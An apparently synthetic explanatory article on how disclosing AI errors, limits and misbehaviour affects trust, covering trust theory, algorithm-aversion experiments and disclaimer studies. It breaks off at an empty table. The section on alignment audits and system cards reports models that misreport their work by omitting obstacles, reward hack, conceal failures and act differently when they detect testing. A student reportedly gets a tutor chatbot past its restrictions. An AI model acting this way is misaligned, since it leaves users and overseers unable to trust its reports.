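# How disclosing the flaws of AI systems affects trust

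## What trust is and what counts as disclosing a flaw

Flaw disclosure is the practice of telling users or the public that an AI system makes errors, has limits or has misbehaved. The disclosure can come from an organization that wants people to use the system, even though it gives them a reason to hesitate. For example, a chatbot company displays a warning under the answer box that the chatbot can make mistakes. A hospital tells its doctors which patients a diagnostic program handles badly. A developer of large AI models publishes safety test results with each release, including the poor ones.

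Several fields have studied how news of a flaw affects trust. Human factors researchers, who look at how people work with machines, have studied pilots and plant operators for decades. Organisational psychologists study how employees come to trust a manager, and communication researchers study companies in crises. They do not all mean the same thing by "trust", which explains some apparent disagreements between their results.

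### Trust, reliance and calibration

The most often borrowed definition of trust comes from workplace research. *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995) defines it as "the willingness of a party to be vulnerable to the actions of another party". The trusting party expects the other to do something that matters to it, whether or not it can monitor or control the other. Trust is therefore a person's willingness to depend on a system or organisation despite the risk that it will fail them.

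Trust involves risk by definition. Mayer and colleagues adopt the sociologist Niklas Luhmann's distinction between trust and confidence. Trust means choosing in the knowledge that the choice could go wrong, so someone who leaves home every morning without a weapon, and never considers doing otherwise, has only confidence. Many chatbot users may also have only confidence, if it has never occurred to them that an answer could be invented. A disclosure then makes them weigh the risk for the first time, so researchers can measure trust in the strict sense only from that point on. Trust also requires more than predictability. A boss who always punishes whoever brings bad news is predictable, which is why nobody risks bringing him any.

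Trust is a state of the person who depends on a system or organisation, while trustworthiness is how far that system or organisation deserves the trust. Either can change without the other. Publishing a flaw, for example, changes people's view of the software but not the software itself.

Reliance is what people do, such as following an AI's advice, rather than what they say they feel. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review of research on people and automated machinery, treats trust as an attitude and reliance as a behaviour, with an intention between them. Many things besides trust can affect reliance. An operator may trust an automatic controller but have no time to switch it on, and an office worker may distrust a program but use it all day because the employer requires it. A questionnaire and a log of people's choices can therefore show different effects of the same disclosure.

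Trust is calibrated when it matches the system's performance. Lee and See call trust that exceeds the system's capabilities overtrust, and trust that falls short of them distrust. They illustrate relying too much with the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, whose navigation system malfunctioned and whose crew did not step in, so the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. Their example of relying too little is paper mill operators who rejected automated controllers and so lost much of the benefit the controllers could have provided.

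An invented example shows why a fall in trust can be an improvement. Suppose an AI answers 100 yes-or-no questions and gets 70 right. A user who follows it 90 times must accept at least 20 wrong answers, because only 70 are right. A user who follows it 40 times rejects at least 30 right ones. Now suppose a warning about the AI's errors makes each user follow the AI 20 fewer times, so that the overtrusting user follows it 70 times and the distrustful user 20 times. The table gives the number of correct decisions each would reach, assuming that a user who rejects an answer picks the opposite one.

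| Answers followed, out of 100 | Correct decisions if the user rejects wrong answers first | Correct decisions, on average, if the user rejects at random |
|---|---|---|
| 90 | 80 | 66 |
| 70 | 100 | 58 |
| 40 | 70 | 46 |
| 20 | 50 | 38 |

If both users can tell good answers from bad, the same loss of trust after the warning raises the overtrusting user's correct decisions from 80 to 100 and lowers the distrustful user's from 70 to 50.

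The right-hand column shows that users who cannot tell good answers from bad do worse the more they reject. They would do best to follow the AI every time and be right in 70 cases, unless their own unaided judgement is better than that. So matching the overall rate of 70% is not enough, because users also have to direct their doubt at the wrong answers. Lee and See call part of this functional specificity, meaning how closely a person's trust follows the capabilities of particular functions of a system, and not just of the system as a whole. A warning that a program is unreliable on blurred photographs helps users decide which answers to doubt much more than a warning that it can make mistakes.

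### Ability, integrity and benevolence

Earlier authors had named from one to ten characteristics that make a person seem trustworthy. Mayer and colleagues reduced them to ability, integrity and benevolence, and illustrated the three with the example of an employee considering a mentor.

Ability is skill within a particular domain. A mentor, for example, has to know the profession and the company. Skill in one domain does not carry over to another, so colleagues may trust someone to do technical analysis but not to call an important customer. Integrity means keeping to principles that the trusting person finds acceptable. People judge it from past conduct, others' reports, and whether words and actions agree. A firm that pursues profit above all else is consistent, but it lacks integrity in this sense for anyone who rejects that principle. Benevolence is the wish to do the trusting person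 good, apart from any profit motive. If an employee confides a mistake to a skilled and honest manager who has no attachment to them, the manager might still use it in whatever way helps the company most.

A perceived lack of any of these can undermine trust. Mayer and colleagues also proposed that integrity matters most early in a relationship, when people have heard about the other party but haven't dealt with it enough to judge its goodwill. Most of the public is in roughly that position with AI companies.

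Disclosing a flaw can strengthen some of these grounds for trust and weaken others. If a company announces unprompted that its model invents court cases, the flaw counts against ability, but volunteering the information may count in favor of the company's integrity. If the company keeps selling the model to lawyers, readers may start to doubt its benevolence. A single question about "trust" combines these effects, so it can show no change when two large effects cancel out.

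The scheme needs some adjustment for machines, because Mayer and colleagues limited their definition to parties that people perceive as acting with a will of their own. Lee and See allow the trusted agent to be a machine, and they replace ability with performance, integrity with process, and benevolence with purpose. Performance is what the automation does and how reliably. Process is how it works and whether its algorithms suit the situation. Purpose is why its designers built it and whether people use it as intended. On this account the goodwill is the designers', which is one reason people so easily take news about a model as news about its maker.

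The original terms fit companies better, though researchers sort qualities under them differently. In *Transparency and Public Communication Foster Trust in AI Companies*, Prissé, Mussagulova and Ho (2025) represent benevolence by whether a company considers its technology's effects on society and listens to customers, and integrity by whether it follows its own, national or international standards. They count transparency as part of ability because they use the word mainly for how well a company can understand and influence how its technology makes decisions. Mayer and colleagues would connect openness with integrity or benevolence. A finding about "transparency" may therefore have nothing to do with admitting faults, so it helps to check what the participants read.

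### Kinds of flaw and objects of trust

An error is a wrong output in a particular case, as when a program calls a malignant mole harmless. A known limit is a condition under which errors are more likely, and the developer can state it before any user runs into it. Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026) disclosed such a limit in *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, an experiment on explainable AI (software that displays reasons for its outputs). They told one group of participants that slightly rotating, blurring or brightening a photograph of a skin lesion could greatly change the program's prediction, even though the lesion stayed the same.

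Misbehaviour is conduct that goes against what the developer or the user intended, such as deceiving the user, evading a restriction or hiding a failed step. Errors and limits mostly concern a model's ability, while misbehaviour is closer to a matter of integrity. A user who learns that a model gets 30 answers in 100 wrong can ask it to show its checks, but if the model is known to conceal failures, the user has reason to doubt its account of those checks too.

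The borders between kinds of flaw are not sharp. If a coding program reports that all tests passed when two had failed, that is an error if it misread the log, but misbehaviour if its own working notes recorded the two failures and the report left them out. Users see the same false sentence either way, so how they classify it may depend on what the developer tells them.

People can also trust a particular AI model, the company that made it, or AI in general. Lee and See describe a similar range for older automation, from trust in whole institutions to trust in a single mode of one automatic controller. After reading that a chatbot deceived its testers, a person might stop using that chatbot, think less of the company, or become wary of all AI products. Researchers cannot tell these reactions apart if they ask only "how much do you trust AI?"

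### Disclosure compared with what?

Whether a disclosure lowers trust depends on what would have happened without it, and studies differ in the alternative they choose.

The first possible alternative to disclosure is that the company says nothing and nobody ever finds out. Researchers imitate this in experiments by telling some participants more than others. Ventura and colleagues gave 418 people in the United Kingdom one of five introductions to the same skin-lesion program. One had no examples, three showed confident predictions, unconfident predictions or one of each, and the fullest also explained the limit described above. Everyone then judged 15 cases. A design like this isolates the effect of telling people, as long as they don't find out another way.

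A developer can seldom be sure that a flaw will stay hidden, because a journalist, a rival, a victim or a regulator may reveal it. Disclosure by the developer can therefore also be compared with exposure by someone else. The audience learns of the flaw in both cases, and only the speaker differs. Research on self-disclosure, in which an organisation reveals its own problem before anyone else does, rests on this comparison.

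Other studies compare a system that has a disclosed flaw with a system that has none. The difference between the groups then measures the combined effect of the flaw and its disclosure. This comparison helps show how much a failure reduces trust. It doesn't help much in deciding whether to disclose a flaw, because a developer with a flawed model can't choose a flawless one instead, at least until someone fixes the flaw.

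In an invented example, trust on a scale from 0 to 10 is 7 among people who hear of no flaw, 5 among those who hear of one from the company, and 3 among those who hear of it from a newspaper. Trust after disclosure is two points lower than if the flaw had stayed hidden but two points higher than if a newspaper had exposed it, so two sound experiments could report opposite effects if they used different comparisons. If the chance of exposure is *p*, the expected trust from keeping silent is 7(1 − *p*) + 3*p*, or 7 − 4*p*. This is less than 5 when *p* is greater than one half, so the company can then expect more trust if it discloses the flaw.

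That sum measures only the amount of trust. People may read the same product description and report the same 7 whether the system has no flaw or the company hid one. Their trust is well calibrated in the first case and too high in the second, but researchers can't tell the two cases apart from a trust questionnaire unless they also know how well the system performs.

### Alignment audits and system cards

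An alignment audit tests whether a model behaves as its developer intends by looking for deception, sabotage or other unwanted conduct. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) lists adversarial auditing alongside fixed tests for problems the company already knows about and monitoring of models during training and deployment. According to a summary by the Ukrainian news outlet РБК-Украина, *OpenAI обнаружила слепую зону безопасности ИИ* (2026), the fixed tests check, among other things, whether a model misleads users, acts without permission or hides obstacles to completing a task. In adversarial auditing, AI agents search for misconduct that neither ordinary use nor the fixed tests reveal.

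The same summary mentions two difficulties that matter for calibration. What an adversarial audit finds depends on the auditor's access and resources, and it does not show how often the fault occurs in real use. More capable models also detect signs that they are being tested and behave differently, so an audit that finds no fault is hard to interpret too. The user of the imaginary AI above could compare their trust with a known figure, 70%, but a member of the public who reads an audit finding may learn that a model can deceive without getting a usable estimate of how often it will.

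Auditors may work for the developer or come from outside. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* (2026) describes a six-week pilot in which staff from Transluce, a research organisation, work inside OpenAI. They are to review how well the company's own tests capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking (scoring well on a task without doing what the task was for). Transluce intends to report to the public as well as to OpenAI. A flaw reported this way would not quite be either self-disclosure or exposure, because an outsider would be reporting it with the company's agreement.

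Most audit results reach the public through a system card, the report a developer publishes with a model to describe its tests, limits and risks. OpenAI describes its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) as a detailed report of the company's own work. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5.5 (2026) covers the model's knowledge of chemical and biological weapons, its skill at cyberattacks and AI research, its handling of harmful requests, and its conduct when operating a computer on its own. Anthropic's card for an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, includes an alignment assessment of the model's reward hacking, capability for sabotage, and awareness of being tested.

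In November 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol did about as well as the earlier GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but were more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work. OpenAI reported this in its card for the two models, and Mowshowitz (2026) reproduces the card's main points in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

This is a developer's own disclosure of misbehaviour, and it gives customers a specific reason to check the models' progress reports more closely. If they do, they rely less on the models where the warning applies. They may also think better of OpenAI for printing the sentence, or worse of it for releasing the models, but that is trust in the company rather than in the models' reports, and it needs a separate measurement.

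## How people react when they see an AI make mistakes

People often learn of an AI system's flaws by seeing it make mistakes. A navigation program sends a driver into a traffic jam, or a chatbot gets a sum wrong, and the user decides whether to keep relying on it. Psychologists have studied this reaction mostly with forecasting programs, because researchers can compare a forecast with the outcome and pay participants for accuracy. Their best-known finding, called algorithm aversion, is that people choose a human over an algorithm that performs better, especially after seeing the algorithm make a mistake.

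### Betting on a model or on oneself

*Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) coined the term and reported five experiments. In the first, 361 people in a university laboratory played business school admissions officers. They received eight facts about each of several real past applicants, such as test scores and interview quality, and predicted how well each applicant had done compared with classmates, as a percentile. The researchers told them that "thoughtful analysts" had built a statistical model to make the same predictions from the same facts.

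The researchers then randomly assigned participants to four groups. One group saw 15 of the model's forecasts, each with the student's true percentile. Another made 15 forecasts of their own and got the same feedback. A third did both, so they could compare their own errors with the model's. The control group skipped this stage. Everyone then chose whether the model's forecasts or their own would determine their pay for ten forecasts, at a dollar for each one within five percentiles of the truth. The researchers used this choice to measure reliance on the model.

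The model's forecasts were more accurate than the participants', though not very accurate. They missed by about 23 percentiles on average, compared with about 27 for the participants. Over the ten paid rounds, using the model would have earned participants $1.78, compared with $1.38 for using their own forecasts, so the model was the better choice for people in every group.

The published paper shows the choices in a bar chart, and Collins recounted them from the public data in *An example data analysis*. *Reproducing the original findings* gives the corresponding counts for a larger online experiment from the paper, in which 1,036 people predicted how US states rank by number of departing airline passengers.

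| What participants saw before choosing | Chose the model, business school task | Chose the model, airline task |
|---|---|---|
| Neither forecaster | 59 of 91 (65%) | 145 of 267 (54%) |
| Their own forecasts | 57 of 90 (63%) | 157 of 261 (60%) |
| The model's forecasts | 23 of 90 (26%) | 111 of 253 (44%) |
| Both | 21 of 90 (23%) | 106 of 255 (42%) |

Participants who had watched the model make forecasts were less likely to bet on it, by about 40 percentage points in the business school task and 14 in the airline task. Seeing their own forecasts go wrong had little effect on their choice. Across the five experiments, 83% of those who saw both forecasters saw the model do better, yet they were among the least likely to choose it. The pattern also appeared when the alternative was another participant's forecasts, so pride in their own forecasts does not fully explain it.

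The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. In the airline task, the model's errors were about half as large as the participants', which may be why fewer people abandoned it, but the two tasks also differed in pay, setting and number of paid forecasts. In an earlier airline experiment with 410 people, the drop in use of the model among those who had seen it outperform them was not statistically significant (p = 0.11). Dietvorst and colleagues ran the larger version partly because some similar studies had given weaker results.

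Participants who had watched the model forecast judged its accuracy better but made worse choices. In the business school task, the control group guessed that the model would come within five percentiles 47% of the time, while people who had watched only the model guessed 28%. Earnings of $1.78 from ten forecasts imply a true rate of about 18%, so watching the model had corrected much of an overestimate. But those who had watched only the model also overestimated themselves, putting their own rate at 33% when participants managed about 14%. To choose well, they needed to know which forecaster was better, but they had lowered only their estimate of the model and so rated themselves above it. They answered these questions after choosing, so some may have been justifying their choice.

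People who had watched both forecasters guessed 37% for the model and 32% for themselves, but 77% of them still bet on themselves. Across the experiments, most people who were equally confident in the model and the human chose the human. A developer who publishes an AI's error rate but not the error rate of the people it would replace may therefore make readers worse at deciding whether to use the AI, even though they know more about it.

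Dietvorst and colleagues concluded that people will be much more willing to use algorithms whose errors they do not see. Hiding the errors would have helped their participants, because the model was always the better choice. If the model had been worse than the participants, hiding its errors would have cost them money.

### Which mistakes put people off

In both control groups most people chose the model, so the experiments do not show a general dislike of algorithms. Other researchers have not found a strong dislike either. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, argue that people prefer algorithmic to human judgement. Antoniou (2025), in *Understanding the Source of Algorithmic Aversion*, asked people to evaluate answers to economic questions and varied what they were told about whether a human or an algorithm had produced them. The participants showed no systematic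 preference for the human answers. A meta-analysis by Li found a small and decreasing reluctance to accept AI.

*Understanding algorithm aversion* reports an experiment in which participants did not use human advice more than automated advice overall. After bad advice, however, they reduced their use of the automated adviser significantly more than their use of the human one.

In a 2026 conference abstract, *People Avoid Algorithms (and Other People) After Seeing Them Make Blatant Mistakes*, Müller-Trede, Sajons and Shvartsman question whether people react more harshly to machines' mistakes than to human ones. They call a mistake blatant if even people with limited expertise confidently recognise it as one. In the airline task, for example, most Americans would know at once that a forecast placing California 25th of the 50 states was wrong. Few would notice an equally large error for Missouri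 until they saw the correct rank.

The four experiments included a numerical estimation task with a predictive model and a reasoning task with a large language model. In both, blatant mistakes put people off more than mistakes that were equally wrong but harder to spot. Participants also avoided another person who made a blatant mistake, much as they avoided the algorithm. A direct replication of an influential study suggested that blatant mistakes also contributed to the aversion found in that study. The abstract gives no effect sizes, so it does not rule out that people were still somewhat harder on the algorithm than on the person.

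This seems to conflict with the 2015 experiments, in which seeing human errors did not make participants significantly less likely to choose the human. But in most of those experiments the human was the participant, and people may excuse their own mistakes. When the human was someone else, seeing that person's errors lowered confidence in them from 3.11 to 2.79 on a five-point scale. The 2015 participants also rated the model better than people at avoiding obvious mistakes, so an obvious mistake by the model would have surprised them more and given them more reason to change their minds.

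*Human Learning about AI* (2024) suggests why an AI's mistakes on easy problems reduce trust so much. In its laboratory experiments, participants expected ChatGPT to do better on maths problems that people find easier, but its performance on those problems was not correlated with their difficulty for people. Anyone who reasons this way will conclude from a failure on an easy problem that the AI would also fail on harder ones. The paper also reports a field experiment with a parenting-advice chatbot, in which equally uninformative answers reduced trust and continued use more when they were further from what a sensible person might have said.

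People who judge an AI by its silliest answers may reject a useful system, or keep trusting one whose errors are hard to see. A lawyer will notice if a chatbot misspells the client's name, but may miss an error that can do far more damage, such as a plausible case summary that gets the ruling wrong. Disclosing these hard-to-see errors tells users what they could not easily learn by watching the system.

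### Learning from mistakes and being the normal choice

People may also forgive human errors more easily because they expect humans to improve. In four of their experiments, Dietvorst and colleagues asked participants to compare the model and the human forecaster on a scale from 1 (the model is much better) to 5 (the human is much better). Average ratings for learning from mistakes were between 3.7 and 3.9. Participants' own forecasts showed little sign of such learning. In the airline task, the average error was 8.3 places both in practice, among people who saw both forecasters, and in the paid round, among all participants.

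In seven preregistered studies, Reich, Kaju and Maglio (2022), in *How to overcome algorithm aversion*, found that consumers tend to avoid algorithmic advice because they assume that algorithms, unlike people, cannot learn from mistakes. In some studies they showed participants past results in which the algorithm's performance improved over time. In others they changed only the algorithm's name, to one that suggested learning. Evidence of learning increased participants' trust in the algorithm and made them more likely to choose it when the choice had real consequences for them.

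Participants in those studies read about the improvement, but seeing it happen can also work. In *Watch Me Improve* (2021), people relied equally on unfamiliar human and algorithmic advisers, but their reliance differed once they had got to know the advisers and seen them err. Showing people that the adviser could learn offset that difference. Neither approach guarantees calibrated trust. A chatbot may repeat a mistake after a user has corrected it, in which case describing it as a system that learns could raise trust too far.

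People may judge algorithms harshly partly because they judge anything new harshly. Tariq, Fugelsang and Koehler (2025), in *Using conventional framing to offset bias against algorithmic errors*, had 594 people read about a college that tested how well it screened applicants. In the test, the screener missed 16 of 30 former students who had failed to graduate. Some participants read that the screener was a human officer, and others that it was an algorithm. The researchers independently varied whether they described officers or algorithms as the conventional method, saying that the college had used it for ten years, that 85% of the field used it, and that the admissions system depended on it.

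Participants rated from 1 to 6 how serious the mistake was and how much it concerned them, and the researchers averaged the two ratings.

| Conventional method | Rating when the algorithm erred | Rating when the human erred | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human officers | 5.01 | 4.23 | 0.78 |
| Algorithms | 4.91 | 4.60 | 0.31 |

Calling algorithms conventional cut the difference between ratings of the human and the algorithm by more than half. Most of the change came from ratings of the human, which became 0.37 harsher, while ratings of the algorithm became only 0.10 milder. As AI becomes an ordinary part of office work, people may become less tolerant of human errors without becoming much more tolerant of AI errors. The framing had an especially strong effect on recommendations for the future. When algorithms were described as conventional, people who read about an error were biased against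 the human who made it.

Researchers have tried many other remedies. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, by Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, found that people were more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they could adjust its forecasts, even slightly. Capogrosso, Treffers and Welpe (2025), in *Interaction Context is Key*, combined 89 effect sizes from 32 experimental studies of remedies and found an overall effect of 0.23. If that is in standard deviations, as is usual, and willingness to use the algorithm follows a bell curve, the average person who gets a remedy is more willing than about 59% of those who get none. Changes to the setting in which people encounter the algorithm had the largest effect, 0.55, or about 71% on the same assumptions. The researchers recommend testing, for example, whether it helps to tell people how many others found the algorithm useful.

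An average effect of 0.23 is small, so rewording the introduction does not eliminate aversion. These remedies are also designed only to increase use of the algorithm, and telling people that many others found a program useful could increase reliance on a bad program as easily as on a good one.

### Severity, timing and earlier praise

The forecasting experiments showed people a series of errors of different sizes. In *How Misclassification Severity and Timing Influence User Trust in AI Image Classification*, Freel, Pias and colleagues (2025) instead varied the severity and timing of a single error. Their 364 participants played either military operators looking for security risks or social media moderators protecting children from harmful images, and each saw an AI classify 14 images. For some participants the AI made no mistakes, and for the others it wrongly flagged one harmless image as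 dangerous, at the start, at the end or at a random point. A separate group of 117 people had already sorted the possible mistakes into severe and mild.

Participants then rated their trust from 1 to 5. Trust averaged 3.03 in the high-severity groups and 3.27 in the low-severity groups. It was lowest, at 2.72, when a severe error came last, compared with 3.35 when a mild error came last. One participant wrote: "It 'only' made one mistake, but it was a really big one."

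Everyone who saw an error saw the AI get the other 13 of 14 images right. Lower trust after a severe error can still be reasonable, because a false alarm that leads soldiers to shoot does more harm than one that hides a holiday photograph. The position of a single error is a much weaker reason to change how much one trusts the AI. Participants rated their trust right after the last image, so those whose error came last had it fresh in their minds, and the experiment can't show whether their trust would still have been lower a day later. Freel and colleagues warn that designers could exploit this by arranging for a session to end on correct answers.

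The result about timing needs some caution. Each of the 16 conditions had only about 23 people, and when the researchers left out the groups that saw no error, the combined effect of severity and timing was no longer significant (p = 0.08). They also cite robot studies with conflicting results, including one in which severe errors did more damage at the beginning.

The researchers conclude that people forgave late, severe errors more readily in the social media setting than in the military one. Compared with no error, a severe final error lowered trust by 0.55 points in the social media setting, which was not statistically significant, and by 0.85 points in the military setting, which was. But a drop of 0.55 on a five-point scale is not small, and with groups of this size, a real drop could easily fail to reach significance. The overall analysis found no significant main effect of setting.

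People also already have expectations of an AI when they see it make an error, and the company's own advertising may have raised them. Manne (2025) reports in *UB study finds framing can boost employee confidence in AI* that University at Buffalo researchers gave more than 300 working adults workplace scenarios in which they relied on an AI for decisions. Some participants read a description of the AI as highly competent, and others read a neutral one. The researchers then told them that the AI had made no errors, minor errors or major errors.

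*Building Trust in AI*, by Gonzalez, Amo and Das Smith, found that people who heard an AI praised trusted it more and were more forgiving of its minor errors. After major errors, trust fell sharply however the AI had been described. The paper's abstract emphasises the benefit of presenting the AI as capable, while the university's article gives equal weight to the fall in trust after a major error. In the article, Gonzalez also warns that employees who feel misled by exaggerated claims will be hard to win back. That is plausible, but the reported results show only that praise failed to protect trust after a major error, not that it made the fall worse.

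### Watching an error and reading about one

Participants in the forecasting and image experiments saw errors happen, while those in the admissions and workplace scenarios read that errors had happened, which is much closer to reading a published disclosure. None of these experiments showed errors to one group and described the same errors to another, so they can't establish whether seeing errors or reading about them harms trust more. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* doesn't distinguish between the two when it says that people avoid algorithms after "learning that they are imperfect".

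Reading about an algorithm's errors does harm its reputation. Tariq and colleagues' participants only read about the 16 missed students, yet they judged the algorithm more harshly than the human officer for the same result. But they were rating a fictional college with nothing at stake, and the Buffalo researchers asked about planned actions. Whether people would stop using an everyday tool after reading such a report is a question about reliance, which the betting experiments measured more directly.

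A written report can make it easier to compare forecasters. After 15 rounds of seeing the model's forecasts and their own, the business school participants still guessed that the model came within five percentiles about twice as often as it did. They could have learned from one sentence that the model did this 18% of the time and they did it 14% of the time. That was the information they most needed, though it might not have changed their bets.

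A report can also leave out successes that a user would see. A news story about one spectacular failure, for example, doesn't show the many good answers that someone who uses a chatbot all day sees. In the image experiment, some people who saw an error at the start changed their minds as correct answers followed. But a report can also describe errors that a user would never recognise. A patient can't tell that a program has misclassified a mole until a doctor or the developer points it out.

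A user who catches a mistake unaided also doesn't learn whether the company would have admitted it.

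## Telling users about an AI's limits and uncertainty

Developers can warn users about an AI's mistakes by describing its weaknesses on an introductory screen, printing a warning with every answer, or marking the answers that are most likely to be wrong. These messages take little effort to add, and if they work, users can calibrate their trust without first suffering from the errors.

Researchers have measured how such messages affect the trust people report, how often they follow the AI, and how many correct decisions they make.

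### Explaining a limit before people start

In the skin-lesion experiment by Ventura and colleagues, the fullest introduction included a warning that slight edits to a photograph could greatly change the program's prediction. One might expect this warning to lower readers' trust in the program.

For each of 15 cases, participants saw the photograph, a melanoma score and a reliability score, which showed how closely the image resembled those in the program's training data. They also saw a map of the areas of the photograph that had influenced the prediction. They then rated the prediction from 0 to 100 on how much they trusted it, how trustworthy it seemed and how accurate they thought it was. The two trust ratings were almost identical, so the researchers combined them.

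People who had read about the limit trusted the predictions more than people who had read the shortest introduction, with average ratings of 73 and 67. They also rated the predictions' accuracy about 6 points higher. Both differences remained when the researchers controlled for people's knowledge, familiarity with similar programs, time taken and general tendency to trust AI. A general trust questionnaire after the task showed a similar gap, but that gap was no longer significant after the same controls.

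The warning itself may have had little to do with the higher ratings. The shortest introduction had no example predictions, while the one with the warning also had two examples and explained what their scores implied. The introduction with both kinds of example but no warning is a better comparison. Its readers gave an average rating of 71, and the difference of 2 points was not significant. A fuller introduction may therefore raise trust a little, while admitting that the program is fragile had no clear effect in either direction. With only about 80 people per group, the experiment could easily have missed an effect of a few points.

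Whether the warning improved calibration is less clear. Higher trust is better calibrated only if the lower level of trust was too low. The researchers calculated how far people's ratings were from six measures of the program's performance, such as its share of correct predictions. People who read the warning differed significantly from those who read the shortest introduction on three of the six measures for trust and on four for estimated accuracy. Ventura and colleagues describe the effect as reliable in their abstract but inconsistent in their discussion, and leave the detailed results to a supplement.

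The cases people saw appeared to matter much more than the introduction. The study used five sets of 15 cases, each with a different mix of right and wrong predictions. The set people saw explained about 31% of the variation in how well their case-by-case trust was calibrated, and the introduction explained about 3% more.

But much of that 31% could arise even if people noticed nothing. If everyone rated every prediction 70, those who saw a set with 70% of the predictions right would count as perfectly calibrated, while those who saw a set with 50% right would be 20 points off. The set of cases explained 6.4% of the variation in the trust ratings themselves and the introduction another 5.4%, so they mattered about equally.

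Ventura and colleagues cite earlier controlled studies in which the accuracy people observed often influenced their trust and reliance more than the accuracy researchers had stated. People must see outcomes to observe accuracy. In the skin-lesion experiment, only the researchers knew the true diagnoses, which may be why the study found no sign that participants' judgements improved over the 15 cases. Participants also never had to act on a prediction, so the experiment measured trust but not reliance or the quality of decisions.

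### Error rates and general warnings

*Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition of AI bias* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) reports three experiments that measured how people use an AI's advice after a warning. Participants played clinicians who followed a simple rule to diagnose a fictitious disease from images of tissue. For some, a sample was positive if it had more dark cells than light ones, and for the others, if it had more light cells than dark ones.

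A simulated AI recommended a diagnosis for each of 60 samples. It was right about 50 and wrong about the other 10, which all had the same 60–40 mixture of colours. Participants then classified 25 more samples without the AI, to test whether they had adopted its error.

The first experiment had 175 students. Some read that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong, some read that 80% were correct, and the rest read nothing about its accuracy. The second and third experiments, with 198 and 243 people recruited online, tested a general warning that AI systems can make mistakes and be biased. In the third, some people read the warning but never received advice from the AI.

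The table shows how often each group misclassified samples containing the mixture that the AI always got wrong. The figures for the second experiment are averages across the two versions of its task.

| Experiment | What participants read | Errors with the AI on | Errors after the AI was off |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | "20% wrong" | 13% | 7% |
| First | "80% correct" | 20% | 13% |
| First | Nothing about accuracy | 29% | 19% |
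| Second | General warning | 17% | 14% |
| Second | No warning | 30% | 28% |
| Third | General warning | 32% | 15% |
| Third | No warning | 35% | 24% |
| Third | General warning, never had the AI | 4% | 6% |

People who never had the AI got only 4% of these samples wrong in the first phase, so the right answer was easy to see. Most of the other groups' errors must have come from following bad advice. In the first two experiments, people who read "20% wrong" or the general warning made roughly half as many of these errors as people who got no message. They also did about as well as the others on the samples where the AI was right. They therefore relied less on the AI when it was wrong and made more correct decisions.

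The third experiment was a preregistered repeat of the second, but the same warning made no significant difference while the AI was on. The warning may still have reduced the habit people kept once the AI was off. At that point, AI users who had not read the warning made significantly more errors than people who had never had the AI, while those who had read it did not. But the two groups of AI users did not differ significantly from each other, so this is weak evidence.

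The warning did not noticeably change reported trust either. In the third experiment, participants rated their trust in healthcare AI from 1 to 9. The average was 6.24 among people who used the AI after a warning and 6.31 among those who used it without one.

Vicente and Matute conclude that it is better to emphasise an AI's error rate than its accuracy rate. People who read "20% wrong" made fewer errors than those who read "80% correct", but the difference was not significant. They also cite earlier experiments by Kim and Song, who found that either wording lowered trust and made people less likely to accept an AI's recommendations, with no difference between the two. The case for stating an error rate at all is therefore stronger than the case for a particular wording.

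After the first experiment, participants estimated how often the AI had been wrong, which was about 17% of the time. People who had read nothing about its accuracy came closest, estimating 22% on average. Those who had read "20% wrong" estimated 27%, and those who had read "80% correct" estimated 35%. Yet the people with the best estimate had followed the bad advice most often. Knowing roughly how often an AI errs does not help much unless people also check each answer, and the warning may have worked by making them check.

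That would also explain why warnings fail in other settings. Vicente and Matute cite a study by Vered and colleagues in which participants learned about an AI's limits and possible sources of error but still followed its incorrect advice. Anyone who could count cells could catch the AI's errors in the tissue task, but some kinds of answers are harder to check.

### A disclaimer in every answer

People read an introductory warning once and may soon forget it. Bo, Kumar and colleagues, in *Disclosures & Disclaimers*, tested a warning that a chatbot repeated throughout the conversation. In 2024, 199 students in a Canadian university course on databases answered a difficult assignment question alone, then could revise their answer with help from a chatbot tutor built on GPT-4. For some students, the tutor ended its replies with a reminder to check what it had written.

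The tutor handled the question badly, which made the question a useful test of overreliance. Students' scores on it fell by an average of 0.10 out of one mark after they used the tutor, but their confidence in their answers rose by almost one point on a seven-point scale.

Scores fell by 0.05 among students who saw the disclaimer and by 0.14 among those who did not, a difference that was just short of statistical significance (p = 0.06). Students who saw the disclaimer also made slightly fewer changes to their answers (1.04 compared with 1.26), but chance could easily explain that gap (p = 0.19). The two groups' ratings of trust, helpfulness and intention to use the tutor did not differ significantly.

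Bo and colleagues write that the disclaimers improved students' performance and recommend them as an easy way to reduce overreliance. Their data support the more cautious claim that the disclaimers may have reduced the harm from a tutor that gave bad advice. The experiment can't show how the disclaimers would have affected students with a good tutor, who might have lost marks by doubting correct explanations. The researchers also warn that the effect may wear off as people get used to the message.

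The disclaimer led students to write longer messages to the tutor. The messages averaged 26 words, compared with 22 among students who saw no disclaimer, and the difference was significant. The students may have been adding details or explaining their reasoning so that the tutor would make fewer mistakes.

In the same experiment, some students read either the tutor's full instructions or a short summary of its goals and restrictions before using it. The summary explained, for example, that the tutor would give hints but no direct solutions. Students who read either version then expected the tutor to be more helpful. After using it, they lowered their ratings of its helpfulness by 1.28 points on a seven-point scale, compared with 0.83 among students who had read an unrelated text.

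A statement of limits can therefore raise expectations if it also lists what the system is good for. Reading the full instructions also helped, because those students' confidence rose less after they used the unreliable tutor. But publishing the restrictions encouraged some students to try to break them, and one reported getting the tutor to go off topic and write code.

Students wanted more specific information than the disclaimer gave them, including statistics on the tutor's accuracy, a confidence percentage for each answer, and references to course material. One wanted a guarantee that "any mistakes are on [LLM Tutor] and not on me". A disclaimer instead makes the student responsible for checking the answer, without making it any easier to check.

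### Doubt about a particular answer

A confidence percentage for each answer, or a few words at its start, would show users which answers to doubt. The choice of words can make a large difference to how often people rely on an answer. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) lists the rates for various opening phrases.

| Opening phrase | People relied on the answer |
|---|---|
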